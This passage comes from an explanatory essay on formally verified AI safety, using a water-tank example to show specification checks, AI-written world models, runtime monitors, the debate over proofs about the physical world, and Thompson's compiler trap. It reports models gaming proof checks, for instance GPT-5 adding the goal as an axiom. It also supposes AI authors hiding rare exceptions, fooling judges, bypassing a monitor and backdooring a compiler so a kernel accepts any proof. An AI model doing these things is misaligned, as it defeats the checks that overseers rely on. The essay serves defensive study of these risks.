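A similar substitution works for mathematics problems that have a definite answer. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tries to prove the same Lean statement with two different answers filled in. If both proofs succeed, the statement doesn't determine the answer. This method flagged 225 statements, and both of the study's judges called 187 of them unfaithful to the original problems. They called 17 faithful, but reversed all 17 verdicts when told that two answers had been proved.

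### Looking for vacuous assumptions

A theorem is vacuous if its assumptions contradict each other. A tool tests for this by replacing the conclusion with False and running a prover. If the prover succeeds, the theorem is vacuous.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks for this and other faults on about 10,000 Lean problems, some of them versions of the same problem. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a proof that something was wrong. One benchmark problem was meant to assume that N was the smallest period of a sequence, so it required that no smaller number be a period. But shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero always counts as a period and the assumption could never hold.

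The standard check would pass the AI system's tank rule, because the level stays below 9.5 m in plenty of runs and so the assumptions don't contradict each other. A related check would catch the fault. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that drops one assumption at a time and tries the original proof again. The tank proof still works without the assumption that describes the controller, which is suspicious because the theorem is supposed to be about the controller.

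These checks rarely raise false alarms, but they miss most errors because a theorem can be free of contradictions and still be about the wrong tank. When Che and colleagues tested their check on 1,527 labelled statements, 88 to 96 per cent of the statements it flagged were unfaithful, but by one measure it caught only about 8 per cent of the unfaithful ones.

### Comparing independent translations

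If several models translate the same text separately, the places where they differ are worth checking. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this on the numerical eligibility criteria of 96 clinical trials, such as minimum age. One model turned the criteria into a Dafny condition. Another read the same text and wrote a program to decide who was eligible, and Dafny checked whether the two matched.

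Maji asked one model to read the text literally and another to infer what the doctors meant. When GPT-4.1 mini did both, the two readings matched for 59.3 per cent of the documents that Maji could compare. The strongest pair of models matched for only 34.4 per cent. The different instructions explain part of the disagreement, but patients and doctors could easily read a criterion in those two ways.

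Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than disagreement. An early version of Maji gave both models the same list of facts extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt because the list had already settled the points on which the models could have differed. In the later version, one model's program passed by calling the other model's condition instead of working out its own.

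Different models can also make the same mistake, since they learn from much of the same text. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this agreement as independent confirmation.

### Asking the user

Disagreements between candidates can also show what to ask the person whose intention matters. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several programs from one request, looks for an input on which they differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, it asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps duplicates.

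In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly judged from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method has a clear advantage over the others because it asks the only person who knows what was meant, in terms that person understands.

A water engineer who has never seen a formal specification could answer "The level goes from 5 m to 11 m in six minutes. Is that acceptable?" The question "The tank stays empty for a day. Is that acceptable?" would be just as easy, and the answer would expose a requirement missing even from the intended rule. But users only answer the questions they get, so a person or a program has to think of asking about the empty tank.

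### Expert review

Experts who compare the formal and informal versions can catch errors of any kind, but they miss many. The statements in miniF2F and ProofNet contained errors even though people wrote them with care.

Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. In one of the audits by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76 and 91 per cent of cases. In one case, they disagreed about whether a theorem had stated a required property that followed automatically from the type of object it mentioned. AI systems later found two errors, both confirmed by Lean, that the majority of reviewers had missed.

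Reviewers do better with evidence than with the text alone. Che and colleagues' tool lets a reviewer drop an assumption or change a number and immediately see whether the theorem still holds. Given the claim that n − m + m = n when m is at most n, the tool drops the assumption and finds the counterexample n = 0, m = 1, where the left side equals 1 because Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers. The counterexample shows the reviewer why the assumption is necessary.

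### When the author is dishonest

The mistakes discussed so far could have been honest. Kim and colleagues used 303 logic problems to test whether models would deliberately distort a translation to get a proof through. When GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the formal statement and the proof in one go, they showed no sign of systematic cheating, even when the prompt encouraged it. They usually reported failure instead.

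The results changed when the researchers finalized the formal statement before asking for the proof. GPT-5 added its own axioms in 107 cases, and in more than half of those the new axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the statement file with the proof file exposes these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the finalized statement, but it sometimes mistranslated the problem beforehand. In one case it noted in its reasoning that a certain reading would make the theorem trivial, then chose that reading. Comparing the files would not reveal a mistranslation, because both contain the same statement. Neither pattern proves an intention to deceive, but a model that did intend to deceive would be harder to catch if it mistranslated the problem than if it added axioms.

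Such an author can also prepare for any check it can predict. For example, it could write a tank rule that is correct except after three readings of exactly 6.1 m, 6.2 m and 6.1 m. Ordinary examples and small changes to the controller would almost certainly miss the exception. If the author can query the automatic judge, it can reword the rule until the judge passes it. Misleading names and comments may fool a back-translator, so it is safer to remove them before translation and to show the translator the definitions as well as the final statement.

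Checks that rest on proof are more reliable. A proof that the AI system's rule is equivalent to one that people wrote covers every case, including strange exceptions. A certificate of strength proves that the specification permits only one behaviour, though that behaviour may itself be harmful. Examples also keep much of their value if people choose them after the specification is finished and the AI system never sees them. Questions to the user help only if the AI system doesn't choose them.

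The simplest protection is for people to write the top-level rule themselves. They will make mistakes, but nobody will have chosen those mistakes to exploit them. Software can then stop an agent from changing the rule. Che and colleagues ran an AI agent 344 times on files with locked statements, and no change to a locked statement got through.

### When there are thousands of lines to review

The intended tank rule fits on one line, but its meaning depends on how the level, the inflow and a run are defined. In a large project, a short final theorem may rest on thousands of lines of such definitions, so Miranda's "much smaller object" may not be small.

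CLEVER's developers spent 15 minutes reviewing each short specification. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 definitions would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. If 5 per cent of the definitions were wrong and the reviewers caught 90 per cent of the errors, five wrong definitions would remain, and one could be enough to void the guarantee.

Reviewers can at least skip the proofs and everything that only the proofs use. When a reviewer approves a statement, Che and colleagues' tool records a fingerprint of all the definitions the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. If any of them changes, the approval lapses. In their example, someone changes one line of the file, rewriting a function that keeps a number within an interval. Every proof still passes, but the function now gives different answers when the interval is empty. The tool sends five theorems back for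 review, including two that don't mention the function.

This means that keeping a review up to date takes little work. Across 229 pairs of successive versions of Lean's mathematics library, the tool sent 118 of 12,898 simulated approvals back for review. Methods that compared the text either missed at least 38 of these or sent back at least 13 times as many.

The first reading still takes a lot of work. Definitions from a widely used library need less attention because many people have already relied on them, though the inverse of the zero matrix still surprises some readers. People can also ask the AI system to prove facts that any correct definition must satisfy, as with the Jacobian on Lean's leaderboard. One such fact might be that closing the inlet never raises the level. Reading ten of these facts is easier than reading a thousand lines, and a wrong definition will often fail one of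 them. Lahiri similarly argues for rules that describe a whole module of a program, since one good rule can replace hundreds about individual functions.

Some definitions in a safety proof for a water tank describe the tank and the water rather than what people want from them. Users can say whether a water level of 11 m is acceptable, but asking them won't reveal how fast the inlet fills the tank.

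## World models written by AI

How fast the inlet fills the tank is a fact about the world, so neither the users nor the proof checker can settle it. Somebody has to put it into the world model, along with every other fact the safety claim depends on.

The specification determines which facts those are. To show that the water stays at or below 10 m, a model needs whatever raises or lowers the level, such as the inlet, the users, rain and leaks. It can leave out the water's temperature. If the water also had to be safe to drink, the model would need the temperature, because bacteria grow faster in warm water. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that a world model need not describe the whole world, but they note that even perfect knowledge of physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to people depends partly on what human cells contain, which somebody has to measure.

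### The scale from 0 to 5

Dalrymple and colleagues grade ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The last column applies each level to the tank.

| Level | Where the world model comes from | What it could mean for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none, and the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A neural network that learned from old logs runs the inlet |
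| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A second network predicts the next level |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from, say, the scientific literature | The generator proposes many equations, and engineers check that it rates the textbook one as likely |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly AI-written, that human experts have fully audited | Water engineers approve every line |
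| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The equation for the level follows from the physics of water |
| 5 | There is none, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The controller never opens the inlet at a reading above 8 m" |

Levels 0 and 5 don't use a world model. At level 0 nobody has written the assumptions down, while the theorem at level 5 needs no assumptions about the water because it is only about the controller's own commands.

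At level 4, a model is a sound abstraction if it allows for whatever the real system does next. The model of the tank tracks only the water level, not the enormous number of molecules, but it is sound if the true level always stays within the range it predicts. Steve Omohundro has argued that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary human experience, which would give level 4 a starting point. Others in the same discussion replied that engineers rarely derive their rules from those laws, and instead use measurements and overbuild to allow for what the rules leave out.

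Programs written by language models can reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. One system can also mix levels, for instance by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### Data can refute a model but not complete it

The tank's world model implies that the level never rises while the inlet is shut. A dry year would give 525,600 readings consistent with this. If the rain from the earlier example then arrives while the tank stands at 9 m and nobody is drawing water, the level reaches 10.2 m in four minutes, and the certificate still passes its check.

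The first reading in the rain, 9.3 m, refutes the model, but no number of dry readings could have shown that the model was complete. Dry readings only let engineers estimate an upper limit on how often it is wrong in similar conditions. If a model were wrong in 3 out of every N minutes on average, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through N independent minutes without an error. So after N such minutes without an error, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/N.

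Small error rates therefore take a very large amount of data to establish. An error rate of one in a million per minute, which guaranteed only 59 per cent safety over a year, would take 5.7 years of perfect predictions to support. One in a billion, which guaranteed 99.95 per cent, would take 5,700 years, or a year of watching 5,700 identical tanks. These figures also assume that the minutes are independent, which isn't true of weather. Confidence at that level has to come mostly from understanding the system and leaving wide margins.

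### How AI systems write models

The 2026 survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* distinguishes three ways to get a world model from machine learning. Engineers can train a network to predict what happens next, prompt a language model to predict it, or have a language model write a program that computes it. A program is the easiest to audit, because people can read it and rerun it exactly, but each new environment needs its own program.

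An AI system usually writes such a program in a loop like the one for proofs, with recorded data in place of the proof checker. It works from a description of the environment, if there is one, and a record of transitions, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. A script runs the recorded actions through the program and reports any mismatch with the recorded states, so that the AI system can correct the program.

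A world model can fit the recorded data too closely. Suppose the tank's log shows the level going from 5 m to 5.8 m and then to 6.5 m with the inlet fully open, and later from 8.7 m to 8.5 m with it shut. The users took 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 m in those three minutes. An AI system might conclude that they always take at least 0.2 m a minute, and a prover could then prove that the level never exceeds 8.8 m. That theorem could turn out to be false on a night when users take less water.

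*Mind-Studio* (2026), which writes models of video games, picks out rare transitions as evidence because common ones mostly repeat the same dynamics. It then selects the program that best predicts transitions it has held back. This helps with events that are rare in the log, but not with events that have never happened.

Another format is the planning domain, which lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one and what each one changes. For example, filling the tank might require a reading of at most 8 m and raise the level by up to 1 m. Planning domains are usually written in a language called PDDL, and a standard planner can then search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

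*UniDomain* (2025) drafts planning domains from robot demonstrations. A language model writes five test problems for each draft, and if a planner solves fewer than 60 per cent of them, the draft goes back for revision. This test catches drafts in which nothing works. But leaving out a condition usually makes problems easier to solve, so a draft that lets the robot fill the tank at 9.5 m could pass.

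*SPAR* (2025), on aerial robots, describes a stricter test. It runs plans made with the drafted domain in a trusted one, which exposes missing conditions. It also runs plans from the trusted domain in the draft, which exposes actions that the draft wrongly forbids. When the draft describes the surroundings, the second kind of error is the dangerous one for a safety proof, because the proof covers only events the model allows.

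These comparisons need a trusted domain, which exists for a benchmark but seldom for a new system. According to *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), researchers without one have often needed human reviewers, which limited how much they could test. *PDDLCoder* (2026) presents a 23-domain benchmark that executes each plan in a simulated environment, but does not claim that a draft whose plans work is equivalent to the original.

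World models of uncertain environments need to be probabilistic programs. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model uses a task description and a small dataset to propose a program that describes how the hidden state starts, how it changes and what the sensors would show. A particle filter then scores the program by keeping many guesses about the hidden state, updating each one as the program predicts, and giving more weight to those that fit the next observation. If few guesses ever fit, the program is probably wrong, and the language model revises it. *CASSANDRA* (2026) describes a similar combination of AI-written code and probabilistic models, and notes that earlier systems mostly assumed deterministic environments or had not dealt with complex random ones.

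People who know the system can supply information missing from the data. A plant operator may know that a contractor tops up the tank by hose every August, even if the log covers only January to June. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to help experts state such knowledge, including what they have never put into words, and to show it as diagrams as well as text. She has also argued against fully automating world modelling, because the model would then contain whatever mistakes or hidden aims the AI system had.

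### A model that passed every test and lost

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini wrote programs to serve as world models of a small chess-like game. A script accepted a program only if it correctly predicted every transition in about 40 games of random moves. A planner then used an accepted program to choose moves against an opponent that searched with the game's true rules.

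Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if neither general has been captured after 100 moves. The rule decides about 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones, who avoid quick losses.

In 20 attempts, GPT-5.4 mini received all the rules except this one. In ten of them, the sample of random games included a case where the rule mattered, and the script rejected all ten programs. It accepted nine of the other ten, and those nine won 34.5 per cent of their games, compared with about 50 per cent for a planner that had the true rules. When GPT-5.4 mini received all the rules, the script accepted all 20 programs, and they won 47.1 per cent of their games.

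The losing programs may have had flaws besides the missing rule, so Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written program that lacked only that rule. The planner won 40.4 per cent of its games with this program, compared with 49.5 per cent with the true rules. The program was right about more than 98 per cent of the positions the planner visited, but wrong about some that decided games.

If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N random games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. With r = 0.025 and 40 games, that is about 36 per cent. With 200 games it falls to 0.6 per cent. But if the rule mattered in one random game in 100,000, even 2,000 games would miss it 98 per cent of the time. An AI system could use a rule this rare to hide something in a world model.

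Random tests are also a poor guide because a planner doesn't act at random. It searches for states in which its model predicts a good result, and some of those look good only because the model is wrong. Likewise, if the tank's old controller kept the level near 5 m, its log won't contain evidence of a pipe from a neighbouring tank that lets water in above 8.5 m. A new controller that stores as much water as possible would raise the water above that level every day.

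More examples did not fix the board-game programs. GPT-5.4 mini and a larger model in the same family translated the rules they received into code but never inferred the missing rule, even from examples chosen to show it. The study is a single-author preprint on small games. On simpler games with complete rules, Aguilar Martín found that programs that passed the test also played well. The tic-tac-toe program was correct in all 5,478 reachable positions.

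### Models that agents write for themselves

Other experiments suggest that AI systems can infer rules when they can try things out. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had an agent write each game's rules as a Python program, check the program against every observation so far, and simplify it as evidence came in. The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4.

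Simplifying a world model is meant to replace special cases with general rules, which are more likely to hold in new situations. It can also do harm by removing a real exception.

A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compared four versions of a simpler agent. The first kept its ideas about the game only as text. The next three successively added a program, instructions to simplify it, and exact checks against the recorded observations. The version with the checks scored highest in all four settings with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. With GPT-5.5, the version that added only a program did worse than the text-only version.

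With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the agent that kept only text completed every public level, using 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov cautions that the games were public before this model came out and that nobody had tested these agents on unseen ones. If strong agents do well without writing a program that people can read, companies will have less commercial reason to pay for one, and the main reason to do so may have to be safety.

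Both studies also have the limit that Rodionov points out. A program that reproduces every past observation may still be wrong about a state nobody has visited.

### Allowing for more than the data show

Engineers have several ways to protect a proof from errors like these. One is deliberate over-approximation, where the model allows more than they expect to happen. For the tank, they can add an unexplained inflow w of 0 to 0.5 m a minute, which covers rain, the contractor's hose and the neighbour's pipe without anyone having to think of each one.

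The original controller then cannot be proved safe. With the inlet shut, the level could rise from 9 m to 9.5, 10 and then 10.5 m, and the engineers would learn from the prover's failure that they need a drain. Suppose they add one that removes 1 m a minute whenever the reading is above 8 m. From 8 m or below, the level can now reach at most 8 + 1 + 0.5 = 9.5 m. Above 8 m it falls by at least 0.5 m a minute, so "the level never exceeds 9.5 m" is a valid certificate.

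This works only if the unexplained inflow really stays under 0.5 m a minute. Engineers could allow for 2 m a minute to be safer, but then the drain would be too small for them to prove anything. Over-approximation makes theorems safer but less useful, and the engineers still need evidence for where to set the limit.

Another protection is to use a set of models and require the proof to hold for each. Suppose the engineers don't know whether leaves will block the drain. A clear drain lowers the water by 1 m a minute and a blocked one by 0.4 m. The worst inflow raises it by 0.5 m a minute, so with a blocked drain the water could rise by 0.1 m a minute until the tank overflowed. A model that used the average drainage rate of 0.7 m a minute would miss this, but requiring a proof for both cases would expose it.

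Uncertainty of this kind, where nobody can justify particular probabilities, is called Knightian. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as uncertain in this way. Nobody can write an accurate and readable model of a person, but a model can list a range of things people might do without assigning probabilities to them. The tank's model already does this for its users. The method assumes that the range includes what people actually do.

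### Weighing several hypotheses

Where probabilities do make sense, engineers can weigh hypotheses by how well each predicts the data. Suppose they think there is a 1 per cent chance that the tank's roof has a hole, which would let in rain one day in ten. Thirty days pass without an unexplained rise in the tank's level. If there were a hole, that would happen only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30), so the chance of a hole falls to about 1 in 2,300. One unexplained rise would make a hole almost certain.

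A cautious system would keep the hypothesis even at 1 in 2,300. It would refuse an action that was harmless if the roof was sound but would flood the town if it had a hole, whereas a system that used only its best model would go ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues think this addresses, at least in theory, machine learning's common fault of being confidently wrong in new situations. They cite Yoshua Bengio's work for a fuller account.

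Computing exact weights for every possible theory is infeasible, so Bengio's approach trains a neural network to produce theories roughly in proportion to their weight, with more plausible theories coming up more often. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to approach the correct weights as the network gets larger and trains for longer. Until then, its error also has to be estimated.

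The calculation also depends on which hypotheses are listed. Nobody had listed the neighbour's pipe, so it got no weight, however long the engineers waited. If the 30 days fell in a dry summer, they were also weak evidence about the roof.

### Testing by intervention

Engineers can also test a model by deliberately putting the tank into states that the old controller never entered. For example, they can fill it to 9 m with the drain ready, or shut the inlet during a storm and watch the level. The AI system that wrote the model must not see the readings before the model is tested against them, or it can fit the model to them.

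Aguilar Martín shows that a single well-chosen game can reveal errors that random testing misses. In Beacon, a game he built for the purpose, each player sees only part of the situation and has to infer the rest. He wrote a faulty program to make that inference, which matched the true answer in all 8,156 checks from random play but then lost every game. When he replaced one of 2,000 random games with a game by a planner that knew the true rules, the program failed the new test, which found four errors.

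No planner has the true rules of the real world. Engineers could run the new controller itself, under supervision and where failure would do little harm, to see which states it steers toward. They could also use a program to search for mismatches between the model and reality. In Beacon, such a search found the fault after examining 17 positions, although Aguilar Martín notes that it could take exponentially long in larger games. For some claims, the decisive experiment would be unacceptable, such as releasing a virus to see whether it spreads.

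### Monitors that notice when the model is wrong

The protections so far apply before the system runs. While the system runs, a monitor compares the model with reality. For the original tank, the monitor could work as follows.

1. Each minute it computes the range of levels that the world model allows next. From 9 m with the inlet shut, that is 8.5 m to 9 m.
2. It compares the next reading with the range.
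3. If the reading is outside, it takes control away from the AI-written controller, shuts the inlet and opens an emergency drain.

When the rain starts, the first reading is 9.3 m. The drain removes 1 m a minute, so the level starts falling with 0.7 m to spare. If users are drawing 0.5 m a minute at the time, the monitor won't detect the rain, but the level will be falling anyway.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same arrangement for self-driving cars. If the car leaves the conditions that its world model covers, a backup system with a shorter specification and weaker assumptions takes over. The backup might only have to stop the car safely. Ammann favours a variant in which the system blocks any action that would leave the backup unable to recover. Engineers then need proofs about only the next few steps, which are easier to get than proofs about a year.

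Rodionov's first agent came with a small monitor of this kind, a program that ran the agent's plan in the real game one action at a time, compared each new screen with the prediction, and stopped the plan at the first difference. But the agent could bypass the monitor by sending actions directly to the game. A monitor for an untrusted AI system has to control the only route to the inlet.

Monitors also work only if an error shows up before it does harm. A burst pipe that added 1.2 m in a minute would raise the water from 9 m to 10.2 m before the next reading. If the sensor stuck at 8.7 m with the inlet shut, the readings would look as if nobody was drawing water, even while rain filled the tank. Finally, some actions have no safe mode. A laboratory can't take back a DNA sequence it has sent to a customer.

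A safety proof about a world model applies to the real world only if the model is accurate, and a monitor checks whether it is. One critic of guaranteed safe AI has said that monitors are an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is right about an unconditional guarantee, but a proof about a world model doesn't provide one.

### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson, the critic Omohundro replied to in 2024, argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs will not provide strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and at best will provide guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

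One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

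He thinks the threats that matter most are much harder to model than a landing. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating years of its effects in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed for such a simulation don't exist either. A Google project mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

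Dickson adds that a proof would not be easy to check, because a customer can't tell whether the machine they have is the one the proof describes. It could have a hidden circuit or a manufacturing fault. He expects AI to help with theorem proving, but to give decisive help with modelling only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late.

### The replies

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that proofs can account for uncertainty in the model, and that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible.

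That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work, while an attacker needs only one that does. The AI system's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can read, in which case an accurate model exists but auditors can't use it.

Ammann's main reply to the critics is that a model can be right without being exact. A model that only has to show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees needs neither the precise temperature nor every detail of the starting conditions. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface, which means simulating tiny patches of membrane instead of a body. She accepts that this over-approximation would also reject some useful gene therapies.

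She concedes that this is beyond present abilities. It would also miss some dangers. Dickson points out that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimates that proposals of this kind would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He notes that the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown.

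Omohundro replied with the example of bridges. Engineers have built millions of them with equations and design rules, and most are reliable for decades. He said an AI system could design a bridge and prove in Lean that it follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof. Another participant answered that engineers wrote those rules for people who want the bridge to stand. He thought he could follow all of them and still design a bridge that collapsed. Omohundro agreed that today's practices would not withstand powerful adversaries, and said the proofs should cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries.

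The difficulty is specifying that class. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A commenter asked how anybody could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The calculation is impossible in a model of basic physics and trivial in a circuit diagram, because power supplies in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro replied that proofs can't prevent physical failures but can bound their probability and limit the damage.

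### Where each side is right

For software, Omohundro and Ammann have the better case. A program's environment is mostly other programs and an attacker whose abilities people can list, and AI systems already write proofs about such things. Dickson agrees that formal verification is valuable for software. The remaining risk comes from what the list omits, such as the fault in Lean's runtime that let a tiny archive file overwrite memory.

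Tanks, power grids and drones in a fenced area come next. A few numbers describe them well enough, engineers can measure how wrong the model has been, and a backup can usually make the system safe. A proof with wide margins and a monitor would be worth much more than the rough estimate that Dickson allows, though he is still right that such a proof is no guarantee about the world. For cars in open traffic, he expects only that onboard proofs about approximate models will save lives. Ammann similarly expects the approach to work best where the science is solid and the dynamics aren't chaotic.

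Dickson is right for now about new viruses, persuasion and misinformation. Ammann herself doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. Part of the DNA problem is easier, though. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose synthesizers that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That requires a list of those pathogens and a way to compare sequences, but hardly any biology in the world model. It would do nothing against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

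The evidence since 2024 on what AI can contribute is mixed. Dickson was too pessimistic about AI writing models. All the programs in the board-game study cost about $2 to generate, and agents now work out the rules of unfamiliar games by experiment. But experiments in a game give immediate results, and a player who loses can start again. Cheaper programs don't shorten the wait for rain or for the results of a clinical trial, so collecting evidence is still the slow part for most physical systems.

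The question of which machine the proof describes also remains open. Ammann suggested cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware in her reply, and in the 2026 thesis she lists this among the problems that ARIA's programme still has to solve.

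## The circularity objection and the replies to it

Even if AI systems could describe tanks, power grids and viruses well enough, some people would object that the plan goes round in a circle:

1. People want a proof that an AI system is safe because they don't trust AI systems of that kind.
2. An AI system of that kind writes the proof, and also the specification and the world model that the proof starts from.
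3. So nobody can be more confident in the result than in the AI system that wrote it.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the full plan fairly. Step 3 doesn't follow from them, because it also assumes that nobody can be more confident in a piece of work than in its author. That assumption doesn't always hold. For example, anyone can confirm the two factors of 6,895,601 with one multiplication, whoever supplied them.

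How much the author matters depends on how often bad work passes the check. Suppose only one in ten of the things an AI system writes is right, and good work always passes. Out of 1,000 proofs, 100 are then valid and 900 flawed. If the kernel wrongly accepts one flawed proof in 1,000, about one passes along with the 100 valid ones, so a proof that has passed is valid about 99 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for the other parts. The pass rates are only illustrations, and an author who searched for faults in the kernel would get flawed proofs accepted more often than 1 time in 1,000.

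| What the AI system wrote | How people check it | How often bad work passes | Chance that work which passed is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A kernel checks it | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| Specification | People test and review it | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| World model | A script compares it with data its author has seen | Always | 10% |
| World model | Engineers compare it with new readings | Half the time | 18% |

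The guarantee needs all three parts to be right, so confidence in it should be no higher than confidence in the weakest part. In the example, that limit is 18 per cent, and a better kernel would not raise it. Step 3 holds for any part where good and bad work pass equally often.

### Where the circle breaks

For proofs, step 3 is false. The kernel applies fixed rules that don't depend on who wrote the proof. Human readers are less impartial. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found a faulty step, which a kernel would have rejected immediately.

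For specifications, step 3 is partly true. In a forum discussion, Omohundro said that the plan doesn't depend on trustworthy AI. Another participant agreed about proofs but expected to need an AI to generate the right specifications. People do have a standard that the AI system didn't write, namely what they want, and the tests of fidelity use it to expose some bad specifications.

Tegmark and Omohundro prefer that people, not the AI system, write the specification, but people make mistakes too. They consider it easy, for example, to write a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A system with that code could still satisfy a rule that nobody can launch without the code.

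For world models, step 3 is true unless some evidence comes from outside the author. In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ammann said it is best to think of the world model as separate from the AI system. But keeping the world model separate from the controller doesn't help if one AI system wrote both. Suppose it has never considered that rain could get into the tank. Its controller then has no drain, its world model has no rain, and the proof goes through because both contain the same mistake. If somebody else had written the world model and included rain, the proof would have failed and the engineers would have learned that they needed a drain.

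Outside evidence can be an engineer's knowledge of the roof or readings that the AI system has never seen, and it can go out of date. Ammann gave two reasons why testing an AI system is not enough. The system might avoid showing its faults during the tests, and a powerful system is likely to push the world into conditions that nobody foresaw. The second reason also applies to tests of a world model, because the readings describe the world before the AI system started changing it.

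### A compiler that hides its own fault

Anyone who trusts a kernel also has to trust the compiler that built it. Thompson (1984) explained why this matters in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which describes how to plant a fault that nobody can find by reading source code.

The main Unix compiler translated C and was itself written in C, so each version had to compile the next. Thompson began with a harmless example of what this makes possible. Suppose programmers want C to have a new symbol, `\v`, for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler can't translate the symbol, so they write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compile it once. The resulting compiler can translate `\v`, so they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number no longer appears anywhere in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the one before.

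The attack works in the same way.

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that opened any account.
2. He made another change, so that whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it put both changes back.
3. He compiled this source once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He removed both changes from the source.

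Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would now find nothing wrong, and recompiling everything from clean source would not help. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not write entirely yourself, however closely you examine its source.

An AI system that had once controlled a C++ compiler could have altered it to build a version of Lean's official kernel that accepts any proof containing a certain odd name. People could read the kernel's source, or prove things about it, without finding the trap. A proof that goes down to the machine code, like Candle's, would expose it, provided that the tools that checked the proof had not been tampered with.

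*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a practical answer that requires a second compiler. That compiler can be slow and produce poor code, as long as it doesn't contain the same trap.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result is a compiler that should do what the source says, although its machine code differs from the suspect's because the two compilers translate differently.
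2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean and was built from that source by an earlier copy of itself, the two files should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way produce the same output from the same source. If the suspect contains Thompson's trap, the files differ. Wheeler proved that the method works and applied it to GCC, a large, widely used compiler. Identical files show only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so people still have to read the source.

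Wheeler's method can work without a fully trusted compiler, as long as the two compilers it uses haven't been corrupted in the same way. That would be harder to establish if one company's AI models had written or maintained both. Using an older compiler helps, because one released in 2010 cannot contain a trap that an AI system set in 2026. But Thompson warned that such traps are harder to find in lower-level programs, and that one in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to detect.

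### Whether checking is easier than making

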